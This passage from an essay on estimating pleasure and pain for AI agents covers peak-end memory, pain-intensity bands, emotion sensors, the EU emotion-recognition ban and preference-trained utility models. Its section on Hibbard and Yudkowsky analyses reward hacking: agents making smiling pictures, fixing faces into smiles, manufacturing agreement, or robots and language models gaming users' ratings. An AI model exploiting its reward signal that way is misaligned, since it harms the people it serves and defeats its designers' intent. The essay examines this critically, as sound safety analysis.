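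Hospital patients show a similar pattern. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. Those who had the longer ending reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5) and afterwards rated the whole procedure less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a 10-centimetre line). The evidence that the longer ending changed their behaviour is weaker. Over about five years, 53% of the patients who had it came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, which became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, their reasons for the procedure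 and what the doctors had found.

The same trial suggests that "peak and end" is too narrow a description of what people remember. Average pain correlated with the remembered rating at 0.56, more strongly than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. Duration correlated at only 0.10. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from such studies and found a correlation of 0.58 for the peak-end average. The plain average did about as well, and duration had essentially no effect. Most importantly for an agent, memory behaves like an average, while the formula needs a total. Adding mild pain after severe pain lowers both the peak-end and plain averages, even though it raises the total.

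The peak-end effect varies outside the laboratory. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (2025), Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues compared 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in daily life with the same people's later summaries. Peaks and ends had too much influence on the summaries, but the amount depended on the wording of the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites evidence that the effect weakens after some weeks, and that people largely ignore how a day ended when they look back on the whole day.

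An agent therefore has to optimize for either the feelings or the memory of them, since the best action for one can differ from the best action for the other. Suppose the robot learns from the rating Ana gives the noise at the end of the day. After vacuuming for half an hour at −4, it could continue for ten minutes on a quieter setting, at −2. That would lower her total from −2 to about −2.3 point-hours but raise her peak-end average from −4 to −3, so the robot would learn to vacuum for longer than the floor needs.

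The strongest reason to count feelings as they happen, rather than as they are remembered, is that people seem to endorse the total when they can see it. Kahneman and colleagues report that when people choose between written descriptions of a long trial and a short one, they almost always pick the one with less pain. They mistakenly choose more pain when they compare two memories. Memory matters too, since people live with it long after the experience, but an agent that adds up moments can already count its effects. Three extra minutes of colonoscopy at a pain of 1.7 add about 5 point-minutes of pain. If they leave a milder memory that spares the patient an hour of mild dread at −1 before the next appointment, that prevents 60. The agent would then have a hedonic reason to prolong the procedure, though it would have to predict the dread, and a patient might well object to having their memory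 managed without their consent.

### What the agent stores

The simplest record of pleasure and pain is a single signed number for each moment, but in this record opposite feelings cancel out. If Ben is enjoying a film at +3 while a toothache hurts at −3, the record shows 0, the same as if he felt neither, so an agent that reads only the record will not fetch him a painkiller.

Two channels, one for pleasure and one for pain, record the toothache separately, so the designer can set a limit on pain alone or count pain more heavily than pleasure. They also fit the psychology reasonably well, since Kahneman and colleagues describe a scale from extreme pleasure to extreme distress as two separate scales joined at the neutral point. But the agent has to store how people feel under each option, because the difference between options doesn't show which channel changed. Ben's +1 in the table could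 mean that vacuuming takes him from −1 to 0, which removes a pain, or from 0 to +1, which adds a pleasure. To choose an action by its total, the agent also needs an exchange rate between the two channels, which the estimator sets implicitly when it produces a single number.

The third option is to record how much time each individual spends at each level of intensity. If the order of moments doesn't matter, as the first three conditions imply, this record loses only the differences in intensity within each level. The Welfare Footprint Framework, a method for measuring animal welfare, takes this approach with four bands of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and, at the extreme, excruciating. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* uses "pain" for any felt negative state, including hunger and fear. Disabling pain takes priority over most other behaviour, prevents most enjoyment and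 often needs stronger drugs or higher doses to relieve. Welfare Footprint notes that people sometimes call a pain severe merely because it lasts a long time, so the method keeps intensity strictly separate from duration.

One of its applications compares ways of stunning chickens before slaughter in an electrified water bath. Welfare Footprint estimates these times for an average bird, using the midpoints of uncertain ranges:

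| Setting | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stunning | 62 s | 70 s | 1 s |
| Current set to limit damage to the carcass | 68 s | 156 s | 70 s |

Storing bands is useful because an agent could reject the second setting, which is worse in every band, without deciding how much worse one band is than another. In the household, the bands conflict. Vacuuming now might cause Ana half an hour of hurtful pain and the dog, which is too frightened to eat or settle, half an hour of disabling pain. Waiting causes Ben three hours of annoying pain. If an hour of annoying pain counts as 1, an hour of hurtful pain as h and an hour of disabling pain as d, waiting is better whenever h + d is more than 6. (The values in the first table correspond to h = 4 and d = 5.) The robot only has to determine whether h + d is more than 6, so people who disagree about the exact weights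 may still agree on whether to vacuum now.

Bands also have drawbacks. Two pains near opposite ends of the same band count as equal, while two nearly identical pains on either side of a boundary may get very different weights. The four bands cover only pain, so Bentham's sum would need similar bands for pleasure.

### Trading extreme pain against mild pain

With any finite weights, mild pain adds up just as the oyster's faint pleasure did. If an hour of excruciating pain counts as 10,000 hours of annoying pain, the agent should prefer one person suffering an hour of excruciating pain to 10,001 people each suffering an hour of annoying pain. Many people would say that no amount of annoying pain adds up to excruciating pain.

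Their position has a well-known problem. A hundred hours of pain seems worse than one hour of excruciating pain if the longer pain is only very slightly milder. Ten thousand hours of a slightly milder pain still seems worse than those hundred hours, and so on. If each step makes things worse, then a faint pain that lasts long enough is worse than the original hour. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to hold that at some step, a tiny drop in intensity makes the milder pain preferable however long it lasts. A defender might put that step where pain starts to crowd out every other concern, as the definition of disabling pain suggests. That choice has some merit, but the change is gradual there too, and no estimator could reliably tell which side of the line a frightened dog is on.

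Kahneman and colleagues' proof rules out such breaks by assuming continuity, which means that if one experience is worse than another, it stays worse after a small enough change in intensity. The theorem is therefore no reason to stop believing in such breaks.

A designer can build the break in with a lexical rule, which compares options first on excruciating pain and considers milder pain only to settle ties. This works badly in a planner that deals with probabilities, because almost every action carries some tiny risk of agony and two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, so milder pain will almost never count. Suppose that if the robot acts now, there is a one-in-a-million chance that Ana, woken by the noise, trips over it and breaks her hip, and that there is no such chance if it waits. The robot will wait, even if waiting is certain to leave Ben in disabling pain for a week. Its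 choices would depend on its estimates for very rare accidents, for which it has the least data.

Ignoring very small differences in risk can make the robot's choices inconsistent. If it treats risks as tied when they differ by less than one in a million, plan A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A is riskier than C by more than that margin. The robot's choice may then depend on the order in which it compares the plans. A hard limit on the probability of excruciating pain avoids this problem. The robot discards plans over the limit and adds up pleasure and pain as usual for the rest, but it needs a fallback rule for when every plan is over the limit.

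A large finite weight is simpler. If an hour of agony counts as 10,000 point-hours, a one-in-a-million chance of it subtracts 0.01 point-hours, which leaves the decision about the vacuum unchanged, while a one-in-a-thousand chance subtracts 10 and would dominate the decision. This still permits the trade that many people reject, but only at an exchange rate that someone has stated and can revise. The weight should not be too large, because rounding can then turn it into a lexical rule by accident. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so adding Ben's 3 point-hours to a billion changes nothing.

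### What makes a feeling pleasant

All these records rest on the assumption that moment utility measures something definite. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) divides theories of sensory pleasure into two groups, which require different data.

On the first view, pleasure is part of how an experience feels. Some philosophers think it is a distinctive sensation that runs through every pleasant experience. Others think it is a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in loudness. A single signed number suits the dimension view, because each experience has one position between very unpleasant and very pleasant. If pleasure and pain are distinct sensations, they can occur together, so it is safer to record them as two separate numbers.

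The second group of theories explains pleasure by the person's attitude to an experience, such as wanting it to continue. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that most philosophers of wellbeing favour these theories, largely because a hot bath and a finished crossword are both pleasant but feel nothing alike. The agent then has to store which experience the attitude is about and how strongly the person wants it to continue or stop. Zero is easy to define as an experience the person doesn't mind either way. Equal steps are harder to justify, because they require one wish to be exactly twice as strong as another.

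The record of how unpleasant an experience is will usually agree with the record of whether the person wants it to stop. Ana, for example, finds the noise unpleasant and wants it to stop. The two records can differ when Ben eats a very hot curry. His mouth burns, so an estimator that treats burning as painful will score the meal below zero, but if the robot offers to take the plate away, he will tell it to leave the curry.

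## Measuring feelings from faces, bodies and self-reports

An agent can ask Ben whether he is enjoying his curry, or it can estimate the answer from his face, voice, pulse or brain activity. Every method except asking needs calibration. Researchers record many faces or heartbeats, label each recording with a feeling, and fit a model that predicts the label. The label comes from the person's own report, an observer's judgement, or an assumption about how most people feel in that situation. When a developer calls a sensor 90% accurate, its predictions match labels from one of these sources 90% of the time.

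### Asking people at the time

Momentary self-report comes closest to measuring feelings directly. Ana's phone buzzes, and she rates how she feels from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. The estimator subtracts 5 and multiplies the result by the number of hours the rating covers. If she answers 3 at noon and the next prompt comes at two o'clock, the estimator records a loss of 4 point-hours, though her irritation may have lasted only ten minutes. If the prompts come at random times, such errors tend to cancel out over several weeks, but not over the half-hour in which the robot vacuumed. To judge one action, the agent has to ask during it or very soon afterwards. Asking in the evening would bother her less, but her answer would then depend on how she felt at the most intense moment and at the end.

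Nobody knows how accurate these ratings are, because there is no better measure to compare them with. Researchers can only check that they change as expected, as the students' discomfort readings did when the cold water warmed up. A prompt also interrupts the film Ben is supposed to be rating. If he learns that a score of 0 makes the robot stop, he has a reason to give 0 for a mild annoyance. The dog, a baby or a sleeping Ana can't answer at all, which is the main reason to want sensors.

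### Faces

Facial analysis software finds the face in a video frame. It outputs either the muscle movements it detects, such as raised cheeks or a lowered brow, or a probability for each of several emotions. A designer has to assign values to these outputs, for example +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry one.

Facial software sometimes agrees well with self-reports. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, a review of work on a tutoring program that tracks students' emotions, reports that the software matched what students said they felt 75.6% of the time, once the researchers had grouped similar emotions together. Agreement was 84% for happiness but only 7% for surprise. A hedonic estimator can tolerate some confusion between emotions such as anger and frustration, because it only has to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. Agreement was also over 10% higher for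 feelings the students rated 5, at the top of the scale, than for those they rated 3 or 4. The lower agreement on weaker feelings is more of a problem for a household robot, because most of the feelings it causes are mild.

The wider evidence gives less support for reading feelings from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on six emotions and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. It also concluded that people express each emotion in many other ways, and that the same face can accompany different emotions. Ben may scowl because he is concentrating. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a later meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 people, which found a weak link between emotions and their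 expected facial expressions, with average effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.22.

In the same paper, researchers analysed photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability (the emotion usually produces the expression) and specificity (the expression seldom appears without the emotion). People who judged the photographs also gave different answers when they had read the scenarios.

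Happiness is one of the three, but not every positive emotion comes with a smile. *More than just smiling* examined the faces people make for 22 positive emotions. Five of them, including admiration, had no specific facial behaviour. Another nine had patterns that did not uniquely involve smiling. Relief and gratitude, for example, both came with raised eyebrows and a raised chin. Only the remaining eight had a distinctive pattern that included a smile. If the robot clears the dust and Ben feels relieved, a smile detector could easily miss his relief. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* proposes that an emotion evolved an expression only if showing it to others helped our ancestors more than it harmed them. That explanation gives no reason to expect the face to show everything a person feels.

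There is also good evidence that faces carry information. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions went with particular kinds of occasion across the world. But the study compared faces with occasions such as weddings and fireworks, and did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. Barrett and colleagues do not deny that faces carry information. The dispute is mostly about how much a single face tells an observer who knows nothing else, and on that question the sceptics have the stronger case.

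An estimator should therefore treat a smile as evidence of pleasure, not as a direct measure of it. Suppose half of Ben's moments are pleasant, and he smiles in half of the pleasant ones and, mostly out of politeness, in a fifth of the others. A smile then raises the probability that he is enjoying himself from 50% to about 71%, and a straight face lowers it to about 38%. These figures are invented, but a robot could estimate the real ones by occasionally asking Ben how he feels and comparing his answers with his expression.

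### Voice, skin and heart

Speech software measures pitch, loudness, rhythm and tone, or feeds the raw sound to a neural network. The most useful output for a hedonic estimator is valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the speaker's feelings seem. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner et al., 2023) tested large neural networks on recordings from podcasts. The best valence score was 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement. The networks did well on valence largely because they had implicitly learned to use the words. If Ana sarcastically says "lovely, it's vacuuming again", a network that relies on the words may mistake her annoyance for pleasure.

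The test compared the software's output with listeners' ratings, so 0.638 measures how well the software predicts how Ana sounds to other people. *From seeing to showing* notes a similar focus in research on facial expressions, which has concentrated more on how people perceive them than on how people produce them. A model trained on observers' judgements will copy their mistakes, and a higher score only means that it matches those judgements more closely.

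Skin sensors avoid that problem, but they measure arousal, meaning how worked up someone is, whether with delight or with fury. A wristband records how well the skin conducts a small current. This conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, and software takes its average level or counts its peaks. In the MetaTutor research, skin conductance agreed with students' reports of their emotions only 41% of the time.

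Heart rate has the same limitation, and it also rises when someone climbs stairs. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel et al., 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of people's bodily responses during particular emotions and found no consistent and specific pattern for any emotion. An agent can still use these signals to estimate how strong a feeling is, if it has another way to tell whether the feeling is good or bad.

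### Brain scans

The neurologic pain signature is the best-validated attempt to read an unpleasant feeling from the brain. Wager and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, scanned 114 people in four studies while a device applied heat to their skin. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity, in thousands of small cubes called voxels. A learning algorithm gave each voxel a weight so that the weighted sum would predict how much pain people reported:

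signature response = Σᵥ wᵥ × xᵥ

where xᵥ is the activity in voxel v and wᵥ is its weight. In new participants, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity, so it caught 93% of the painful cases and correctly cleared 93% of the others. A strong opioid painkiller reduced the response substantially. The signature did less well when recently rejected people looked at photographs of their former partners: it told physical from social pain with 85% sensitivity but only 73% specificity.

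Two later findings limit what an agent could do with the neurologic pain signature. Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation on Pain*, asked people to use their imagination to make the heat feel more or less painful. The reported pain changed considerably, but the signature did not. The more plausible explanation is that the signature tracks the signal from the skin and leaves out much of what the mind does with it. People could instead have been wrong about their own pain, but the algorithm was trained on people's reports. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Effect Sizes and Test-Retest Reliability of the fMRI-Based Neurologic Pain Signature*, found that the signature was much better at tracking one person's pain from moment to moment than at showing which of two people was in more pain, which an agent would need to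 know to weigh Ana's pain against Ben's.

A scanner is impractical in a home, but a laboratory could use one to check cheaper sensors, though only for pain from heat and similar causes. Nobody has a comparably well-tested signature for pleasure in general.

### People and animals who cannot report

Sensors matter most when people can't say how they feel, as is often the case with advanced dementia. PainChek, a phone app for care homes, analyses a short video of the resident's face for movements associated with pain. The carer then completes a checklist on things such as the resident's voice, movement and behaviour, and the app combines the results into a score. *Pain Assessment in Dementia* (Atee et al., 2017) compared an early version with the Abbey Pain Scale, which a nurse fills in while watching the patient, and found a correlation of about 0.88.

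That shows the app can replace a nurse filling in a form, but not how well either detects pain. Both depend on what an onlooker can see, so a resident who suffers quietly could get a low score from both. Age may also complicate the calibration. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* describes many studies in which older and younger adults made similar faces, but the evidence on whether they felt the same was mixed. If an older person's face reveals less about the feeling, a model calibrated on younger people will be overconfident about older people's feelings.

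Animals don't report how they feel, so researchers rely on other labels. The Feline Grimace Scale scores a cat's ears, eyes, muzzle, whiskers and head position from 0 to 2 each. *Fully Automated Deep Learning Models with Smartphone Applicability for Prediction of Pain Using the Feline Grimace Scale* (Steagall and colleagues, 2023) describes software that was trained on 3,447 images of cats' faces and predicted the scores with 95.5% accuracy. Here too, accuracy means agreement with people who scored the cats. The scale has some independent support because cats' scores fall after painkillers, which a scorer's prejudices would not explain if the scorer didn't know which cats had been treated.

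In *Explainable Automated Recognition of Emotional States from Canine Facial Expressions*, Boneh-Shitrit and colleagues (2022) filmed 29 Labradors that were either waiting for a treat or unable to reach one. They assumed that the dogs felt positive anticipation in the first situation and frustration in the second, and labelled the videos accordingly. A neural network told the two apart 89% of the time. The household robot would need a similar model for fear of the vacuum, and would have to test it on a dog that isn't a Labrador. Even then, the model would output only a category, and the robot needs to know whether the dog's fear is a −5 or a −2 to decide when to vacuum.

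### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on scientific grounds similar to those of Barrett and colleagues, stating that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations and that the systems are not very reliable or specific. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

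The scope of the ban affects the choice of sensor. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. It doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood from the text of their messages, or a form on which employees report how they feel. Under the Act, physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, so a pain detector isn't an emotion recognition system, though a distress detector probably is. The Commission also interprets the medical exception narrowly, and employers can't rely on it to monitor staff for stress or burnout.

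Elsewhere the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Ana and Ben's robot may read their faces at home. In a care home, the same robot would also see the staff in their workplace.

### A game-playing robot

*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst, 2025) shows how to turn sensor readings into a reward. The robot plays American checkers (draughts) with a person wearing a wrist sensor, while one camera films the player's face and another films the board. The robot is intended for students with learning difficulties, so in a European school the ban would apply to it unless it qualified for the medical exception.

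At each step the robot's software reduces the situation to a state with three parts:

- whether the player is winning, losing or drawing;
- whether the player's face is happy, neutral or angry;
- whether the player's body shows arousal.

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The robot responds by showing a happy, neutral or angry face on its screen and by making the game harder, easier or leaving it alone, which makes nine actions. The reward is

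r = ⅓ × (GameScore + 2 × EmoScore)

EmoScore = FEScore × (1 − e^(−n))

where FEScore is +1 for a happy face and −1 for an angry one, and n is the number of skin conductance peaks. The term in brackets is 0 when there are no peaks, 0.63 for one peak and 0.86 for two, and it approaches 1 as the peaks increase. The face therefore gives the feeling its sign and the skin gives it its size, which is a sensible division of labour given what each sensor can measure. GameScore has nothing to do with feeling. It is +1 when the player is losing and −1 when the player is winning, to keep the robot competitive.

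Some cases show how the two parts combine, if a neutral face counts as zero.

| Player | Face | Peaks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | Happy | 2 | 0.91 |
| Losing | Neutral | 2 | 0.33 |
| Losing | Angry | 0 | 0.33 |
| Winning | Happy | 2 | 0.24 |
| Losing | Angry | 2 | −0.24 |
| Winning | Happy | 0 | −0.33 |

Although emotion has twice the weight of the game, the robot gets a higher reward for beating a player with a blank face (⅓) than for losing to a delighted one (always less than ⅓). The EmoScore is also zero without a peak, so it doesn't distinguish a player who is quietly enjoying the game from one who is quietly seething. To make the reward hedonic, a designer would have to drop the GameScore and find a measure of intensity that also registers calm pleasures.

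Chu and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed record of past interactions, to avoid trial and error on people. To create the record, five people played for about 36 minutes each while the robot acted at random. This produced 232 steps, which covered 63% of the possible combinations of state and action, and the algorithm had to extrapolate to the other 37%.

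The researchers trained six algorithms with 48 settings each and compared each algorithm's estimate of the total future reward with the recorded total, which averaged −1.36. All six tended to overestimate. Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers its estimates for actions that the data don't support, came closest, with an average estimate of −0.39 and an error of 0.23 at its best setting. The worst algorithm's estimates averaged 29.75. Two others, BCQ and Double DQN, were the least sensitive to the choice of settings.

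This test checks how closely an estimate matches the recorded total. That total, −1.36, comes from a robot acting at random, and a policy that had learned anything useful ought to earn more, so a higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake. The results don't show whether anyone enjoyed playing against the trained robot, and with only five players they could hardly have settled that question.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

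Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed a similar reward for machines far more capable than a checkers robot. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine would find the loopholes. He thought it would be safer to make the machine want people to be happy. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines, as the source of their reward. He also warned against reducing the machine's values to average happiness, since that might reward it for the deaths of unhappy people.

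Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked in a 2006 draft book chapter whether such a machine would end up filling the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. His essay *Magical Categories* gives the full argument. It opens with a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed every test on the researchers' own photographs but failed in the field. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

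A smile detector has the same problem. Suppose its training examples include smiles, frowns, cats and boats. One rule that fits them all counts only human smiles, and another also counts a tiny molecular picture of a smile. Both rules fit equally well because the training set contains no such picture. The designer prefers the first because of the detector's purpose, which isn't in the examples.

Hibbard replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that is more accurate than a human and would not mistake a molecule for a face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario is contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

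I would be natural to side with him here, since even ordinary software can tell a drawing from a person.

But the charge of contradiction doesn't fit the 2001 design, which separates the detector from the planner. The planner may correctly distinguish a molecular picture from a happy person, but if the hard-wired detector classifies the picture as a happy person, making more pictures still earns the reward. Yudkowsky made a related point in his answer: a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs of tanks, could have learned the same wrong lesson, which is "foolish" only by the standard of what the programmers wanted.

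By 2004 Hibbard had a better reply, a detector that keeps learning instead of a fixed one. One set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgments. Another set learns how to behave, and is rewarded when the first set recognises happiness. In a later email, Hibbard withdrew the idea of hard-wiring and argued that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. This helps with the tank problem, because someone can tell the machine that it is detecting the weather instead of tanks, but only while people can still correct it. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine could manufacture things that count as agreement, just as it could manufacture things that count as smiles.

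He also argued that a flawless smile detector would not be enough. Suppose it counts exactly the faces that Hibbard himself would call smiles. A weak machine could get those smiles only by pleasing people, so it would behave well, but a powerful one could fix people's faces into permanent smiles, which the detector would correctly count. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this criticism of his first proposal and says the proposal might lead AI systems to "alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness".

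His later designs move away from expressions, and also from hedonic utility. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, has the machine value long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure and give priority to the least happy. It would also go on counting the dead at the lowest possible score, so that it never gains by killing someone miserable. (A hedonic calculation would give them zero.)

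The 2014 book goes further and splits the agent in two. The first part only learns a model of the world, including its people, from records of their conversations with many simple assistants, each of which talks to one person. The second part acts. To evaluate a possible future, it shows a simulation of that future to the model of each person, asks for a rating between 0 and 1, and averages the ratings. The important detail is which version of the person does the rating:

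- If the agent asks the model of Ana as she would be in that future, it can raise the score by changing Ana into someone who rates everything highly.
- If it asks the model of Ana as she is now, changing her later gains it nothing unless she would approve of the change today.

Hibbard chooses the second. It closes the loophole if the model of Ana is accurate, which is a large assumption. But the agent now maximises Ana's present opinion of her future, which can differ from how she would feel in it. Suppose an operation would make her blissful for life, but the idea horrifies her. The 2014 agent would not operate, while an agent that maximised hedonic utility would, if nobody else lost too much by it.

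So the dispute contains two problems that need different remedies. Wiring Ana's face into a smile gives her no pleasure, and a correct hedonic calculation would score it badly. The mistake is to reward the detector's output as though it were the feeling. Operating on her brain to make her blissful would give her pleasure, and better sensors would not stop a hedonic agent from choosing to do it. Anyone who objects to the operation is therefore objecting to the specification of pleasure as the agent's goal.

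Yudkowsky's main point about the detector was right, and Hibbard came to accept much of it. A detector's accuracy on existing faces is weak evidence of its accuracy on whatever an agent produces to satisfy it. This does not establish that every such agent ends in catastrophe. The checkers robot has nine actions and can't rewire anybody, but it could still learn to exploit its detector in a small way. If players tend to smile back at a smiling screen, the robot can collect part of its reward by smiling at them, whether or not they like the game. Language models that learn from users' ratings could exploit those ratings in a similar way. The robot's designer could check for this by asking players how they felt and keeping their answers out of the reward.

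## Predicting how an action will make someone feel

A sensor can detect that Ana is annoyed now, but to choose between vacuuming now and vacuuming in three hours, the robot has to predict how she would feel in each case. The planner's hedonic estimator therefore has to work from the world model's description of a possible future, such as one where Ana is asleep and a vacuum makes noise in the hall for half an hour.

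A designer can predict how an action will make someone feel by training an estimator on people's judgements about which of two situations is more pleasant, writing an equation for how mood responds to events, or asking a language model.

### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it hard to put a number on how pleasant a situation is, but easy to say which of two situations is more pleasant. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) relied on this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* when they built ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements with a section on utilitarianism. For that section, online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. In one pair, the more pleasant scenario is eating an apple that looks sweet but turns out to be sour, and the less pleasant one is making the same mistake with a laundry detergent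 capsule. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

The model reads one scenario at a time and outputs a single number, its utility U. Training assumes that the gap between two utilities determines how likely a person is to prefer one scenario to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

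When the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1.1 makes it 75%, and a gap of 2.2 makes it 90%. The learning algorithm tries to reduce the loss, which is −log P for the order the workers chose. If they preferred A, the loss is 0.29 when the model scores A 1.1 higher and 1.39 when it scores B 1.1 higher. The algorithm raises U(A) relative to U(B) in both cases, but the adjustment is three times as large when the model has the order wrong. After training on thousands of pairs, the model can score a scenario that nobody has ranked, such as "The vacuum woke me an hour after my night shift."

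The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, ranked 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On a harder set, which the researchers had filtered to remove superficial clues, it scored 67.4%. A cruder model that ignored word order scored 67.9% on the ordinary test and 42.6% on the hard one, so many of the easier pairs could be ranked from the choice of words alone. Some of the learned utilities were absurd. Another model, RoBERTa-large, rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. It also gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7, so a planner that used these numbers could choose a different action because its world model had worded the same outcome differently.

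Language models have since improved a great deal. In *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, GPT-4o scored 93.4% on utilitarianism, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 59.7%. The questions differ from those in ETHICS, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 2020 results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's strongest models probably do at least as well, although *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found that general ability was an unreliable guide to scores on ethics datasets. Ranking clear-cut pairs no longer looks like the main obstacle.

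A home robot's world model might predict images instead of sentences. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, trained video models with the same loss. Their dataset ranks 26,670 silent clips, each about 14 seconds long, by pleasantness. Nine workers compared each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least eight agreed. The best model ranked 86.7% of pairs correctly, but it ordered whole lists of three or four clips correctly only 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Most of its skill came from earlier training to recognise human actions. Without that training, it ranked only 63.4% of pairs correctly.

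Workers had also marked which of 27 emotions each clip evoked. A simple model that used only the "joy" ratings ranked pairs with 51% accuracy, close to chance, while one that used all 27 emotions reached 89.6%. The gap is this large partly because the researchers deliberately paired some clips that evoked similar emotions. But a robot's options are often similar too, and an estimator that registers only joy would be of little use for comparing two actions that would both annoy Ana.

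A high score on either dataset shows that a model can predict a consensus, but not that it can predict how a particular person will feel. The ETHICS workers ranked scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the United States, instead of reporting how they felt during a real event. The video workers did watch the clips, but the researchers discarded the pairs they disagreed on, which are the pairs where individual differences matter most. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their labels don't represent individuals' responses accurately, and they discourage using the labels in deployed systems. Ana works nights, so she may be asleep at noon, when a typical person is awake. The robot can add her work schedule to the scenario, but the model will then predict what most onlookers think a night worker would feel.

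### The missing zero

The formula for P uses only the difference between two utilities, so adding 1 to every score would change neither the differences nor the loss. Training on comparisons therefore can't determine which score means "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", and the −1.7 for the half-empty cup doesn't mean that the model predicts displeasure. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that utilities have no fixed zero. They didn't need one because they tested only the order of scenarios.

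An agent that adds up scores needs a zero point. Suppose a robot has time to bring dessert to two guests or crisps to five, and it counts only the guests it serves.

| | Dessert for two | Crisps for five | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as learned | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | Dessert |
| The same scores plus 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 1.3 = 6.5 | Crisps |

Both rows fit the comparison data equally well. The simplest fix is to score every guest under both options, including those who get nothing, so that any constant cancels out. This fails when an action changes how long someone is conscious, as it did in the example where Ana was asleep.

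Neutral anchors are a more general solution. The designer adds situations that people find neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as sitting in a quiet room with nothing much on one's mind, and subtracts the model's score for them from its other scores. In the second row of the table, a correct anchor would score 1, and subtracting it would restore the totals of 2 and 1.5. The anchor has to be quite accurate, though. A score of 0.8 would give corrected totals of 2.4 for the dessert and 2.5 for the crisps, reversing their order. Averaging over many anchors reduces random error, but it doesn't help if most people find a quiet room slightly pleasant.

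The designer can also ask Ana whether she would choose twenty minutes of an experience over ten minutes of it followed by ten of dreamless sleep. The experience's moment utility is above zero if she would choose the full twenty minutes and below zero if she would choose the sleep. Trade-offs between durations also give the ratios between intensities needed to calculate a total.

Those ratios matter because the gap between two learned utilities measures how reliably people agree on which option is better, which is a poor guide to how much better it feels. Almost everyone would rather find £6 than £5, so training pushes the two scores far apart, although the extra pound adds very little pleasure. Filtering out pairs that people disagree about makes this worse, because most of the remaining pairs are near-unanimous, whether the difference in feeling is large or small. Questions about duration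 should be in writing and state the times, since people largely neglect duration when they rely on memory.

### An equation for mood

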